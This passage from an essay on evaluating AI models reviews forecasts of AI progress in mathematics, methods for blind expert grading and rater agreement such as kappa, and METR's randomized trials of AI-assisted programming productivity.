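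Stappers gave Claude the problem in Knuth's words and told it to write down its progress after every experiment. Its fifteenth attempt sorted the points into layers by

s = (i + j + k) mod m,

the remainder when m divides the sum of the coordinates. Every arrow leads from one layer to the next. Random searches then found solutions for small cubes but no pattern, and after the twenty-fifth attempt Claude noted "Need pure math". The twenty-ninth ruled out a whole family of approaches. The thirtieth went back to a solution from the twentieth and found that the choice of arrow in each layer depended on only one coordinate. The thirty-first, about an hour after the start, produced a rule that worked. For the first of the three routes it is:

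- If s = 0, raise i when j = m − 1, and otherwise raise k.
- If s lies between 0 and m − 1, raise k when i = m − 1, and otherwise raise j.
- If s = m − 1, raise k when i = 0, and otherwise raise j.

Stappers checked the rule for every odd m from 3 to 101, and Knuth proved it for all odd m. The coordinate i changes only when s = 0 and j = m − 1, so the route visits every point with one value of i before it moves to the next. While i = 0, k is 2 higher each time the route returns to the layer s = 0. Steps of 2 reach every value of k if m is odd, but only half of them if m is even.

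In interviews with mathematicians that Epoch AI published, Terence Tao said in 2024 that the AIs of the time "just suck at" learning from a failed approach. Claude's log shows it learning from failed approaches several times in an hour.

Knuth reported the failures too. Stappers had to restart Claude after random errors and kept reminding it to document its work. Claude got stuck on even m, and by the end it couldn't run its own programs properly. But within a week Ho Boon Suan, another friend of Knuth's, had used an OpenAI model to find a construction for even m from 8 upwards, and days later GPT-5.4 Pro wrote a 14-page proof that the construction works.

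Knuth's criticisms in 2023 were accurate, but they were a poor predictor of what models could do by 2026. The model he criticized could not count the chapters of a novel, yet within three years a later model in the same line solved one of his research problems.

### What mathematicians and forecasters expected

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024, it showed some of the problems to leading mathematicians. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) quotes Terence Tao as calling them "extremely challenging". He thought that solving them in the near term would take an expert in the area, or perhaps a graduate student in a related field with help from AI and algebra software. In the accompanying paper, he expected AI to be unable to solve them for at least several years. Timothy Gowers, who like Tao holds a Fields Medal, said he had no idea how to solve the ones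 he saw. None of the six models tested solved more than 2% of the problems. Scientific American later wrote that such scores showed the models "lacked the ability to reason".

By March 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 50% of the problems in the benchmark's first three tiers. Epoch AI had meanwhile added a fourth tier of 50 problems that can take experts weeks. The best scores on it rose quickly:

- about 5% at its launch in July 2025
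- 13% for GPT-5 Pro that October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*
- 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026
- 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

The last score is for a revised version of the tier, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that the model had solved the only problem still unsolved, in an article whose title translates as "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen" (henry, 2026, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*).

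OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the solutions to many of its problems, which is an obvious reason to suspect that leaked answers raise its models' scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares results on the problems OpenAI had with results on those Epoch AI had kept back. On the fourth tier, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those kept back, the opposite of what leaked answers would produce. With only 48 problems, the difference could be chance.

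Tao's forecast of progress on FrontierMath was too slow, but the benchmark's problems have known answers, unlike research problems. GPT-6 Astra scored only 3% on Adamczewski and Bloom's open Erdős problems. In the 2024 interviews, Tao also thought it very unlikely that AI would do mathematical research unassisted within three to four years. The AI proofs of 2026 make this forecast look too slow as well, at least for solving problems that people have already posed. Richard Borcherds, another Fields medallist, guessed that AI would overtake human researchers in about ten years. He distrusted colleagues who thought there were things AI would never do, because strong chess players had told him the same about computers decades earlier.

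Forecasters who aren't mathematicians have also expected slower progress than occurred. Some of the forecasts below come from superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score by June 2022 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects | 57%, by superforecasters in 2021 | 68% |
| Best score by June 2022 on MATH, a set of school contest problems | 13%, by the same group | 50% |
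| AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance from superforecasters and 8.6% from AI experts, in a 2022 tournament | Gold in July 2025 |
| A score of at least 90% on FrontierMath's fourth tier by the end of 2026 | 4% chance on the prediction market Manifold | 97.6% in September 2026 |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | About 2035, on the forecasting site Metaculus in November 2026 | November 2026 |

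The Olympiad medal didn't require a perfect score. *Hurtling through 2026* notes that every model failed the sixth and hardest problem. The Manifold figure comes from an undated snapshot of the market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, in which traders thought a score between 60% and 70% was most likely.

The Riemann forecast looks like the worst miss in the table, but some of the predictions behind it were probably months old. The hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, is the most famous problem in mathematics, and AI found a proof, since verified in Lean, about nine years before the forecast date of 2035. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) warns that many people on Metaculus don't keep their numbers current, and in July the site's date had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz thinks the real expectation was somewhat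 earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. Claude did no better, putting the chance at 0.05% when asked about a 40-day window.

People have also expected too much. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky reportedly predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within "three to eight years". Smith (2022), in *Chatbots*, cites this as a warning against AI hype, though Minsky later disputed the quotation. A 2016 survey is better evidence because it covered many AI researchers and many milestones. According to Planned Obsolescence, games and robotics then advanced more slowly than the researchers expected, and language and programming advanced faster.

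Forecasts also swing after a surprise. Wiblin (2026) describes how people began to expect very powerful AI much sooner in early 2025, after the first reasoning models, and then in the second half of the year expected it later than they had originally. In the week of the Riemann proof, the probability on betting markets that somebody would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. That problem asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction, although he thought 5% had been too low.

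Forecasts made since 2021 have mostly underestimated progress in language, programming and mathematics, while earlier forecasts often overestimated progress in robotics and general intelligence. Even the recent pattern may be weaker than it looks, because people write more about forecasts that were badly wrong than about those that came close. Jacob Steinhardt, who ran the 2021 forecasting contest on MMLU and MATH, had expected even less progress on MATH than the superforecasters did. In 2022 he forecast both benchmarks again, and a year later the results fell near the middle of his predicted ranges.

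### When milestones stop surprising

Weizenbaum expected a program to stop impressing people once they understood it, but people can also stop being impressed by today's models just by getting used to them, without understanding them at all.

In August 2026, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, published a post titled *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*. Readers kept asking whether he had heard the latest news, and he replied with a list of developments he knew about. It included OpenAI's ten solved problems and two results that mattered to him personally. In one, researchers who had discussed ideas with ChatGPT proved a conjecture that he and Alex Arkhipov had proposed 16 years earlier. The other went a long way towards answering a question he had raised in 2016, and its authors credited ChatGPT with the main ideas.

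A few years earlier, any of these would have been worth its own post. Aaronson gave each a few lines and wrote that he had spent the previous weeks teaching theoretical computer science to 11- and 12-year-olds with paper, pencils and whiteboards. He was tired of the news, but he hadn't lowered his opinion of AI. In the same post, he called 2026 "pretty clearly the last year" of research in mathematics and theoretical computer science as he had known it.

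## Turning specialists' opinions into a measurement

Caplan, Hofstadter and Knuth each worked alone, asked a model their own questions, and decided for themselves what counted as a good answer. They knew things that no multiple-choice test covers. A tester who follows a fixed procedure can still use much of that knowledge while removing much of the luck and prejudice.

| Step | What it guards against | What it costs |
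|---|---|---|
| Fix the questions before seeing any answers | Picking the questions that flatter or embarrass the model | Nobody can follow up an interesting answer |
| Include human work on the same questions | Comparing the model with an imaginary expert | Skilled people must spend hours on the tasks |
| Hide who wrote each answer | Judging the model's reputation | Someone must strip out names and telltale formatting |
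| Write a rubric | Standards that shift from one answer to the next | Good points that nobody foresaw earn no marks |
| Use several raters who work separately | One person's quirks | Every extra rater adds to the bill |
| Measure how often the raters agree | Mistaking noise for a difference | At least two people must grade the same answers |
| Report every attempt | Passing off luck as ability | The failures become public too |

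Most of the studies below skip at least one step, and their conclusions tend to be weakest where the missing step would have helped.

### Fixing the questions in advance

In February 2026, mathematicians from Stanford, Columbia, Yale and other universities released First Proof, a set of ten questions from real research in fields from algebraic topology to probability. They had solved all ten but had not published the solutions, so no model could have read the answers during training, whereas Claude may have read Fischer's.

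OpenAI ran a model it was still training and claimed correct answers to six. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) gives several reasons for caution. OpenAI's prompt for the sixth question suggested "a BSS barrier type argument", a technique that builds an object piece by piece while keeping certain numbers from crossing a moving barrier. Choosing the technique is often the hard part of a proof, so this was a substantial hint. GPT-5.2 Pro had also apparently solved some of the questions before the set came out, so it is doubtful that all of them were new to OpenAI. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the effort a "chaotic side-sprint" and said its methods left a lot to be desired.

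Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has a reason to look for flaws, but it quotes the hint word for word. The score of six was also OpenAI's own count. Even if all six proofs are right, six out of ten is compatible with a true success rate from 31% to 83%, using the same Wilson interval as before.

First Proof fixed the questions but let each company decide how much help to give and how to count the results. A stricter version would also fix the prompts and the number of attempts, and would have outsiders grade the proofs. It would still be hard to repeat, because later models may train on the published solutions, so each round would need a new set of unpublished results.

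Testers can reuse questions if they keep them secret. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI locks its core questions before each run and aims to keep 65% of the test the same from one run to the next. Forum AI doesn't publish the questions, because AI companies could then train their models to answer them. Outsiders therefore have to trust that Forum AI's questions are fair.

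### Hiding who wrote the answer

Kenneth Colby, who had proposed a computer therapist in 1966, later wrote PARRY, a program that imitated a male patient with paranoia. It searched each sentence the interviewer typed for set words and phrases, then classed the sentence as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. It then adjusted three numbers, for fear, anger and mistrust. An insult raised anger, and a threat of electric shocks raised fear. Finally, it chose a reply from a prewritten list to suit the topic and the three numbers.

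*A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971) reports an early test in which judges rated how paranoid the interviewees seemed, and PARRY resembled real patients well enough. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) describes a harder test. Eight psychiatrists each interviewed a real patient and PARRY by teletype, without knowing that either was a program. Colby and Hilf sent the transcripts in pairs to 100 other psychiatrists, told them that one interviewee was a computer, and asked which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 (51%) were right. Psychiatrists may not know what a program sounds like, so Colby and Hilf also asked 100 members of a computing society. Of the 67 who replied, 32 (48%) were right.

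Popular accounts sometimes give other figures. History of Information, for example, reports that 33 psychiatrists were right 48% of the time, but in the 1972 memo, 48% is the computer scientists' score.

The Dennett study produced almost the same percentage, but it means something very different. According to *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023), the philosopher Daniel Dennett answered ten philosophical questions, and researchers collected four answers to each from GPT-3. They asked 425 people to pick Dennett's answer from the five. The 25 experts on his work were right 51% of the time, while people with no background in philosophy did little better than the 20% expected from guessing.

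A judge who guesses between two transcripts is right half the time, but a judge who guesses among five answers is right only a fifth of the time. Suppose judges recognise the human author in a share k of cases and guess in the rest. If there are m options, their score is

c = k + (1 − k)/m, which gives k = (c − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m).

For PARRY's psychiatrists k is about 2%, and for Dennett's experts it is about 39%. Dennett's experts chose his answer about four times as often as the average GPT-3 answer, since the other 49% of their choices were split among four GPT-3 answers. *From Text to Discovery* (2026) describes Dennett's experts as better than chance but less reliable than anticipated. Experts were right only about half the time in both studies, but only PARRY's psychiatrists did no better than chance.

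Even the PARRY result is weaker than it looks, because with only 41 replies, the true rate among psychiatrists could be anywhere from about 36% to 66%. At 66%, k is about a third, so a sizeable minority of psychiatrists may have been able to spot the program.

Colby's choice of patient helped too. When PARRY recognised nothing in a question, it asked what the interviewer meant, carried on with its topic or started a new one. When asked how he liked the hospital, "Harold Smith" replied that he didn't communicate very much with others. In most conversations that answer would suggest the speaker hadn't understood, but from a man with paranoia it sounds like suspicion. The judges had only transcripts, so they couldn't test this with a follow-up question. Colby and Hilf admitted that PARRY would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing did the interviewing.

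When judges can't tell a model's work from a person's, they have found no usable clue in those particular texts. This is useful to a tester, because judges who can't identify the model can't mark it up or down for being one. Their failure to identify it doesn't show that the model understands its subject or that its answers are right. GPT-3, whose answers fooled Dennett's experts about half the time, belongs to the same family as the model that answered Hofstadter's nonsense questions as if they made sense.

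If judges can tell which answer came from a model, that doesn't count against the model. They may recognise the answer by its tidy headings, or because it is better than anything a person would write in the time allowed. To measure quality, the tester has to ask the judges which answer is better.

### Comparing the model with people

OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark from 2025, compares models with professionals on office work. People with long experience in an occupation set tasks from their own jobs, and each task comes with a professional's finished work. Graders from the same occupation then compare that work with a model's, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or call it a tie. This provides both a human baseline and a blind rating. A grader only has to recognise the better of two legal memos, for example, without needing a theory of what makes one good.

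The results are easy to misread. Suppose graders prefer the model's work in 30% of comparisons, prefer the person's in 50% and call the rest ties. A company could truthfully report either that the model "wins or ties" half the time or that it loses to people by 50 to 30. A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. If nine of a model's ten reports are slightly better than a person's and the tenth would get its user sued, its win rate is still 90%.

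Medicine provides evidence that this matters. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) draws on 26,804 blind choices between pairs of model answers and more than 376,000 rubric ratings, from at least 736 clinicians. It concludes that the answer clinicians prefer is a poor guide to which is safer. The researchers examined whether clinicians favour long answers and whether they mark down cautious ones. Hiding the model's name doesn't correct either habit, so a tester who cares about safety should ask about it separately.

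GDPval results aren't available for every leading model. According to the news site EconoTimes (2026), OpenAI reported none when it released GPT-6 Astra, leaving open whether the model met the economic part of OpenAI's own definition of artificial general intelligence. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a smaller test from November, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two models that top its index of AI capabilities. This is a narrow baseline because it reflects only one employer's standard.

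The result can depend on which human work the AI ideas are compared with. Si and colleagues mostly compared them with proposals that experts had thought up on the spot. *IdeaTaste* (2026) used a much tougher comparison. Six models wrote proposals based on the research literature as of 2025. Without knowing the source, experts then compared some of these with papers that people published in 2026. They judged the AI proposals worse, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, so they don't seem to have been good ideas that people had overlooked.

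Published papers are a selected group, since their authors dropped many weaker ideas. The two studies therefore compared AI with ideas people had produced quickly and with ideas that had survived this selection. The claim that a model "beat human experts" is hard to interpret without knowing how long the experts had and whether anyone had already discarded their weaker ideas.

### Twelve physicists and six AI systems

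Krys read two AI-assisted papers in his old field and reported what impressed him. Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues did something similar in *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (2025), using a panel, a fixed list of questions and a scoring rule.

The researchers' subject was the cuprates, copper-based ceramics that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. Physicists discovered this in 1986 and still disagree about why it happens. A newcomer faces four decades of experiments, some contradictory and some since overturned. The researchers wanted to know whether an AI system could guide someone through this work as an expert would.

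They first collected the references from 15 review articles and added 28 recent experimental papers, for a total of 3,279 papers. A language model labelled 1,726 of these as experimental, based on their titles and abstracts. A panel of 12 specialists then wrote 67 questions and the answers they expected. Some questions have an agreed answer, such as the chemical composition at which a certain change occurs in one of the materials, while others concern unresolved disputes.

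Six systems answered in December 2024. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity used their training and the web. Google's NotebookLM, which answers from documents the user supplies, and a system the researchers built both worked from the 1,726 papers. The researchers' system could also show figures from the papers.

Nine of the experts graded the written answers without seeing the systems' names. They gave 2 for good, 1 for OK and 0 for bad on each of four points:

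- whether the answer gave the different views where physicists disagree
- whether it covered the known experimental facts
- whether it was brief and clear
- whether it cited trustworthy experiments.

Two experts also graded the images from the two systems that could supply them.

NotebookLM came first for balance, coverage and evidence. Its lead in balance over each of the four web-based systems had a p-value below 0.0001, meaning that a gap at least that large would appear less than once in 10,000 times if the two systems were equally good. It was only slightly ahead for brevity, and its lead over Gemini there could easily be luck.

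Guo and colleagues conclude that giving a system the right papers improves its answers. According to the abstract, both systems with the papers outperformed the others, particularly in coverage and evidence, but the paper's statistics don't support this for the researchers' own system. It didn't differ significantly from any of the four web-based systems on coverage, and it probably did worse than three of them, ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini, on evidence. NotebookLM, the other system with the papers, led those three on evidence with p-values between 0.01 and 0.04, and led the researchers' system with a p-value of about 0.0000002. Every system received the same number of grades, so NotebookLM's lead over the researchers' system must have been larger.

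NotebookLM's lead may also be due to its instructions. The researchers told it to write for a reader with a PhD in physics, to prefer experimental sources and to summarise the major points of view. The question they sent to the systems asked only for experimental references, links and a concise answer. One of the four marks rewarded a range of viewpoints, so NotebookLM's instructions in effect included part of the marking scheme. Giving all six systems the same instructions would have shown how much the papers contributed. Many of the researchers work at Google, which makes NotebookLM, but Google also makes Gemini, and the graders didn't know which system had written each answer.

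The study has no human baseline. It concludes that the systems "fall significantly short" of world experts, but no expert answered the questions under the same conditions and was graded blind by the others. One question asked for the evidence that cuprates have a quantum critical point, a change of state at absolute zero that depends on composition instead of temperature. The panel listed ten kinds of evidence that a full answer should include, and the best systems mentioned only a few. A physicist told to answer concisely might well have left out several too.

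The experts' comments are at least as informative as their grades. The experts found the systems surprisingly competent given how difficult the literature is. All six did well on questions whose answer was a specific number, but they did much worse when they had to connect experiments described in different words. They missed papers that bear on quantum critical points but don't contain the phrase, even when those papers were in the collection. NotebookLM cited early evidence about one group of cuprates without mentioning later papers, also in the collection, that had revised it. It also credited neutron scattering with a measurement that the technique can't make and that none of its sources mentioned. The answers all sounded authoritative, so a student would probably have believed them.

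The study would be more helpful if the researchers had reported how often two graders gave the same answer the same mark. The panel built physicists' disputes into the questions and thought that NotebookLM sometimes overemphasized competing viewpoints, but readers can't tell how much the graders themselves disagreed. "OK" from a strict grader may mean the same as "good" from a generous one. The researchers kept only the grades of experts who had marked all six answers to a question, so each grader's strictness or generosity at least applied to every system.

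When the researchers wrote up the results in November 2025, the systems were nearly a year old. Some panel members had already noticed better text from newer models, though the researchers' impression was that these models still couldn't find the right graphs. Few people can grade such answers, and they have limited time, so a study like this will usually describe models that its readers no longer use.

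### Writing the rubric

A three-point scale for "covers the known facts" leaves a lot to the grader's judgement. ByteDance Seed's *Xpertbench* (2026) splits that judgement into much smaller ones. Its 1,346 tasks come from finance, law, medicine and other professions, and most have between 15 and 40 checkpoints. Each checkpoint states one thing that a good answer must contain, and the grader marks it either true or false. Experts weight each checkpoint from 1 to 10, and at least one other expert in the field reviews it.

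Raters will probably agree more often about checkpoints than about overall quality. But some work doesn't suit checkpoints. The makers dropped tasks whose marking depended on subjective preference, and a specialist's opinion is often most valuable on those tasks.

A written list can also help specialists notice more mistakes. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists check a model's answers to questions about the scientists' own papers. The researchers and three of these scientists sorted the mistakes into 20 patterns, and the researchers then tried the list on ten more scientists. These ten readily spotted wrong or incomplete answers without the list, but using it also seemed to help them catch subtle inventions and faulty citations they had overlooked. Ten people are too few to show how large the effect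 is, but any specialist can miss invented details if scientists can miss them in answers about their own papers.

### How often raters agree

Suppose two specialists grade the same 100 answers. They both accept 60, both reject 20, and disagree on the other 20, with each accepting ten that the other rejects. They agree on 80% of the answers, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. Each accepts 70 answers in all, and two people who accepted 70% at random would both accept 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% and both reject 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they would agree on 58% on average.

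Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for this, measures how far raters get from chance towards perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52.

It has the same form as the calculation for PARRY and Dennett. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The same 80% can produce very different values, depending on how many answers the raters accept:

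| Both accept | Both reject | They disagree | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 0.60 |
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 80% | 0.52 |
| 80 | 0 | 20 | 80% | −0.11 |

In the last row, the two specialists each reject ten answers, but never the same one. Neither specialist's rejections are a reliable guide to which answers are bad. This will become more common as models improve, because most answers will be acceptable and the raters' main job will be to find the few that aren't.

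Published studies often report both raw agreement and kappa. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared a model judge's ratings with those of one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese. Raw agreement was 88 to 93%, while kappa was between 0.63 and 0.66. Kappa includes comparisons that either the model or the speaker called a tie, but the raw figure leaves them out. Most of the disagreement was over what counts as a tie.

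Clear standards can help experts agree. Goldfarb and colleagues gave two experts written standards for judging the sources that AI systems cite in answers about the news. The experts' agreement on new examples, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa), was 0.83 for one part of the task and 0.69 for the other. When experts still disagreed after a larger group had discussed a case, the majority decided. This produces a usable answer key, but it counts the minority's answer as wrong even when the disagreement was honest.

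### How disagreement limits a benchmark

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. No experiment can quickly show which of two proposals is better, so the paper uses researchers' preferences as the answer key.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each prompt. Those four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked each score against those of the other pair, because two people who have just talked may agree only because one persuaded the other.

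At first the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. But agreement was 68% among judgements that a researcher felt strongly confident about after the discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. Estimated agreement on the remaining 92 pairs was 77%. A stricter estimate, which uses only the 50 of those pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, is 83%.

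These figures limit how well any model can do. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher spots it with probability a, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

If specialists agree with each other 77% of the time, the probability a that the answer key is right is about 87%. A perfect judge would therefore score about 87%, and a model that picks the better proposal with probability p would score ap + (1 − a)(1 − p).

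| Agreement between researchers | Score of a perfect judge | Score of a judge who is right 75% of the time | Score of a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 62% | 56% | 50% |
| 68% | 80% | 65% | 50% |
| 77% | 87% | 68% | 50% |

Scored against the researchers' first opinions, a perfect judge would beat a coin flip by only 12 points. A score on 92 pairs has a margin of error of about 10 points in either direction, so it would have been hard to distinguish the two from their scores. Filtering the labels roughly tripled the 12-point gap.

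The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the others scored close to chance. The fair comparison for that 60% is the 77% that people achieve, because comparing it with 100% would greatly overstate how far the model had to go. But the 77% is based on few pairs and on ten researchers who may not be typical.

The calculation assumes that a better proposal exists. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More care could fix both problems. In 23% the researchers expected different results, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and experiments might eventually show who was right. In another 21% they gave different weights to importance, novelty and practicality. In those cases neither researcher is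 necessarily mistaken, so there may be no right answer for a model to find.

The filters raised the agreement figure by removing contested proposals, where good judgement would be most valuable. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* worked out that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. Even so, the scoring and discussions took about 90 hours of researchers' time, or roughly an hour for each pair in the final benchmark.

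### Making "vibe-testing" systematic

These steps make opinions easier to compare, but they also remove information that people value in an impression. A specialist who tries a model on her own work finds out whether it suits her, which she can't learn from a panel's average.

Users call this kind of informal trial vibe-testing. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 people about it, nearly all technical and most daily users of AI. Of these, 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had used a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Mostly they tried tasks from their own work and compared models side by side. They cared most about correctness (selected by 92%), clarity (59%) and how well the answer fitted their way of working (41%). The respondents were volunteers from social media, so the survey probably overstates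 how common vibe-testing is.

The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons from blogs, forums, news articles and videos. They concluded that vibe-testers personalize both what they ask, including how much background they give, and what they value in the answer, such as a friendly tone or ready-to-use code.

Itzhak and colleagues then automated both choices for programming problems. Their system starts with a short description of a user, such as a novice Python student. A model turns this into a list of preferences and rewrites standard test problems as that user might put them. Other models then compare two answers from the user's point of view. As a control, the researchers also had the problems reworded without making them personal. These are the shares of comparisons that GPT-5.1 won against GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller OpenAI model:

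| Imagined user | Original problems | Reworded only | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| Researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced | 91% | 93% | 58% |

Personal prompts reversed the result for the beginner and the intermediate user, while ordinary rewording hardly changed it. So two people who disagree about which model is better may both be right, because they ask for different things.

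The exact percentages are less reliable. The users are imaginary, GPT-5.1 helped rewrite the prompts, and both it and its opponent judged the contest they were competing in. A model may write prompts that suit it or rate answers that resemble its own more highly. The tests also allowed only one question and one answer, whereas a real user would reply and might learn more from the second answer than the first.

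The gap between ability and experience persists in the newest models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what its user wants. Most of the feedback he saw was negative. A test that marks only the final answer to a well-defined problem would miss this complaint.

A specialist can make her vibe-test more rigorous without these methods. She writes down 20 tasks from her work and what she would want from each answer. A colleague runs the tasks through two models, then removes the models' names and shuffles the answers before she grades them, so the models' reputations have little influence on her grades. She will know which model does her work better, though the result may not hold for anyone else.

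## Checking reported usefulness against measured results

A specialist who grades 20 answers blind learns how good they are, but not whether the model saves her time, because a good answer can take longer to request, check and repair than doing the work without the model.

A specialist who says "It saved me months" is comparing a project with a version of it that never happened. Schwartz can't redo his calculation without AI to check how many months Claude saved him, because he now knows how it ends. A tester can avoid this problem by collecting many similar tasks, choosing at random which ones the specialist may use AI for, and comparing the times. The choice is random because a specialist who chose for herself would probably use AI where it works best.

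### METR's trial with 16 programmers

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, ran a trial of this kind on the AI tools of February to June 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers who regularly work on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour.

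Each programmer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with AI and without it. METR then simulated a coin flip for each job to decide whether to allow AI. When AI was allowed, the programmer could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. The programmers recorded their screens and reported how long each job took, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for. They finished 246 jobs, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

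Earlier studies had counted lines of code or completed tasks. AI can raise both counts by writing wordier code or splitting the work into smaller pieces, without anybody getting more done. METR avoided this by fixing the jobs before the coin flips and measuring the change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1.

After an adjustment for how hard the programmers had expected each job to be, S was +19%, so the jobs took longer with AI. METR had also asked economists and machine-learning experts to predict the result. Here is what each figure would mean for a job that takes an hour without AI:

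| | Change in time | Length of the job with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Programmers' belief after the trial | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 71 minutes |

The 95% interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so AI may have slowed the programmers only slightly. But a 20% time saving is far outside that range. Expectations influence people's opinions of a model, and the programmers' final estimate was within four percentage points of their own forecast.

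They were fairly good at predicting which jobs would take longer. Their predictions for individual jobs had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, but they were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

The screen recordings show that when the programmers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reading the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said the work took less effort with AI, which might explain why it felt faster, though the trial didn't test that.

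### Objections to the trial

METR examined 21 features of the trial that might explain the slowdown. It found evidence for five of them: the programmers' excessive optimism about AI, their deep knowledge of the code, the size of the projects, the AI's unreliability, and unwritten know-how that the AI lacked. It found evidence against six and couldn't settle the other ten. Several of the 21 are objections that a sceptical reader would raise:

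| Objection | METR's reply |
|---|---|
| Only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before | Those with experience slowed down about as much, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours |
| People overused AI because they were in an experiment | Programmers who reported normal use slowed down about as much |
| AI led people to take on more work per job | They did write 47% more code for each hour they had forecast, but those who said their jobs had grown slowed down less |
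| Some people used AI when they weren't supposed to | METR found three cases in 54 recordings |
| The result depends on how METR measured time | Other measures gave a similar slowdown |

Random assignment made the comparison fair for the tasks on the programmers' lists, but it couldn't show how AI would affect the tasks they left off. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant admits to holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. They also left out large, open-ended projects, where AI might have helped more.

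METR warned against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI could well save time. The programmers in this trial had far more knowledge of their code than the model had. A physicist who tries a model on her own thesis topic is in much the same position, so the trial is better evidence about specialists' reports than about AI's general usefulness.

The participant also thought that anyone still citing the result three months later would be making a mistake.

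### Programmers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The following February, METR (2026) estimated that AI had cut the time per job by 18% for the returning programmers (with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero, so neither result shows a clear effect.

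METR doesn't trust these estimates, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who did, 30 to 50% said they kept some jobs off the list because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding jobs that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. One programmer completed none of the jobs randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made it easier to decline.

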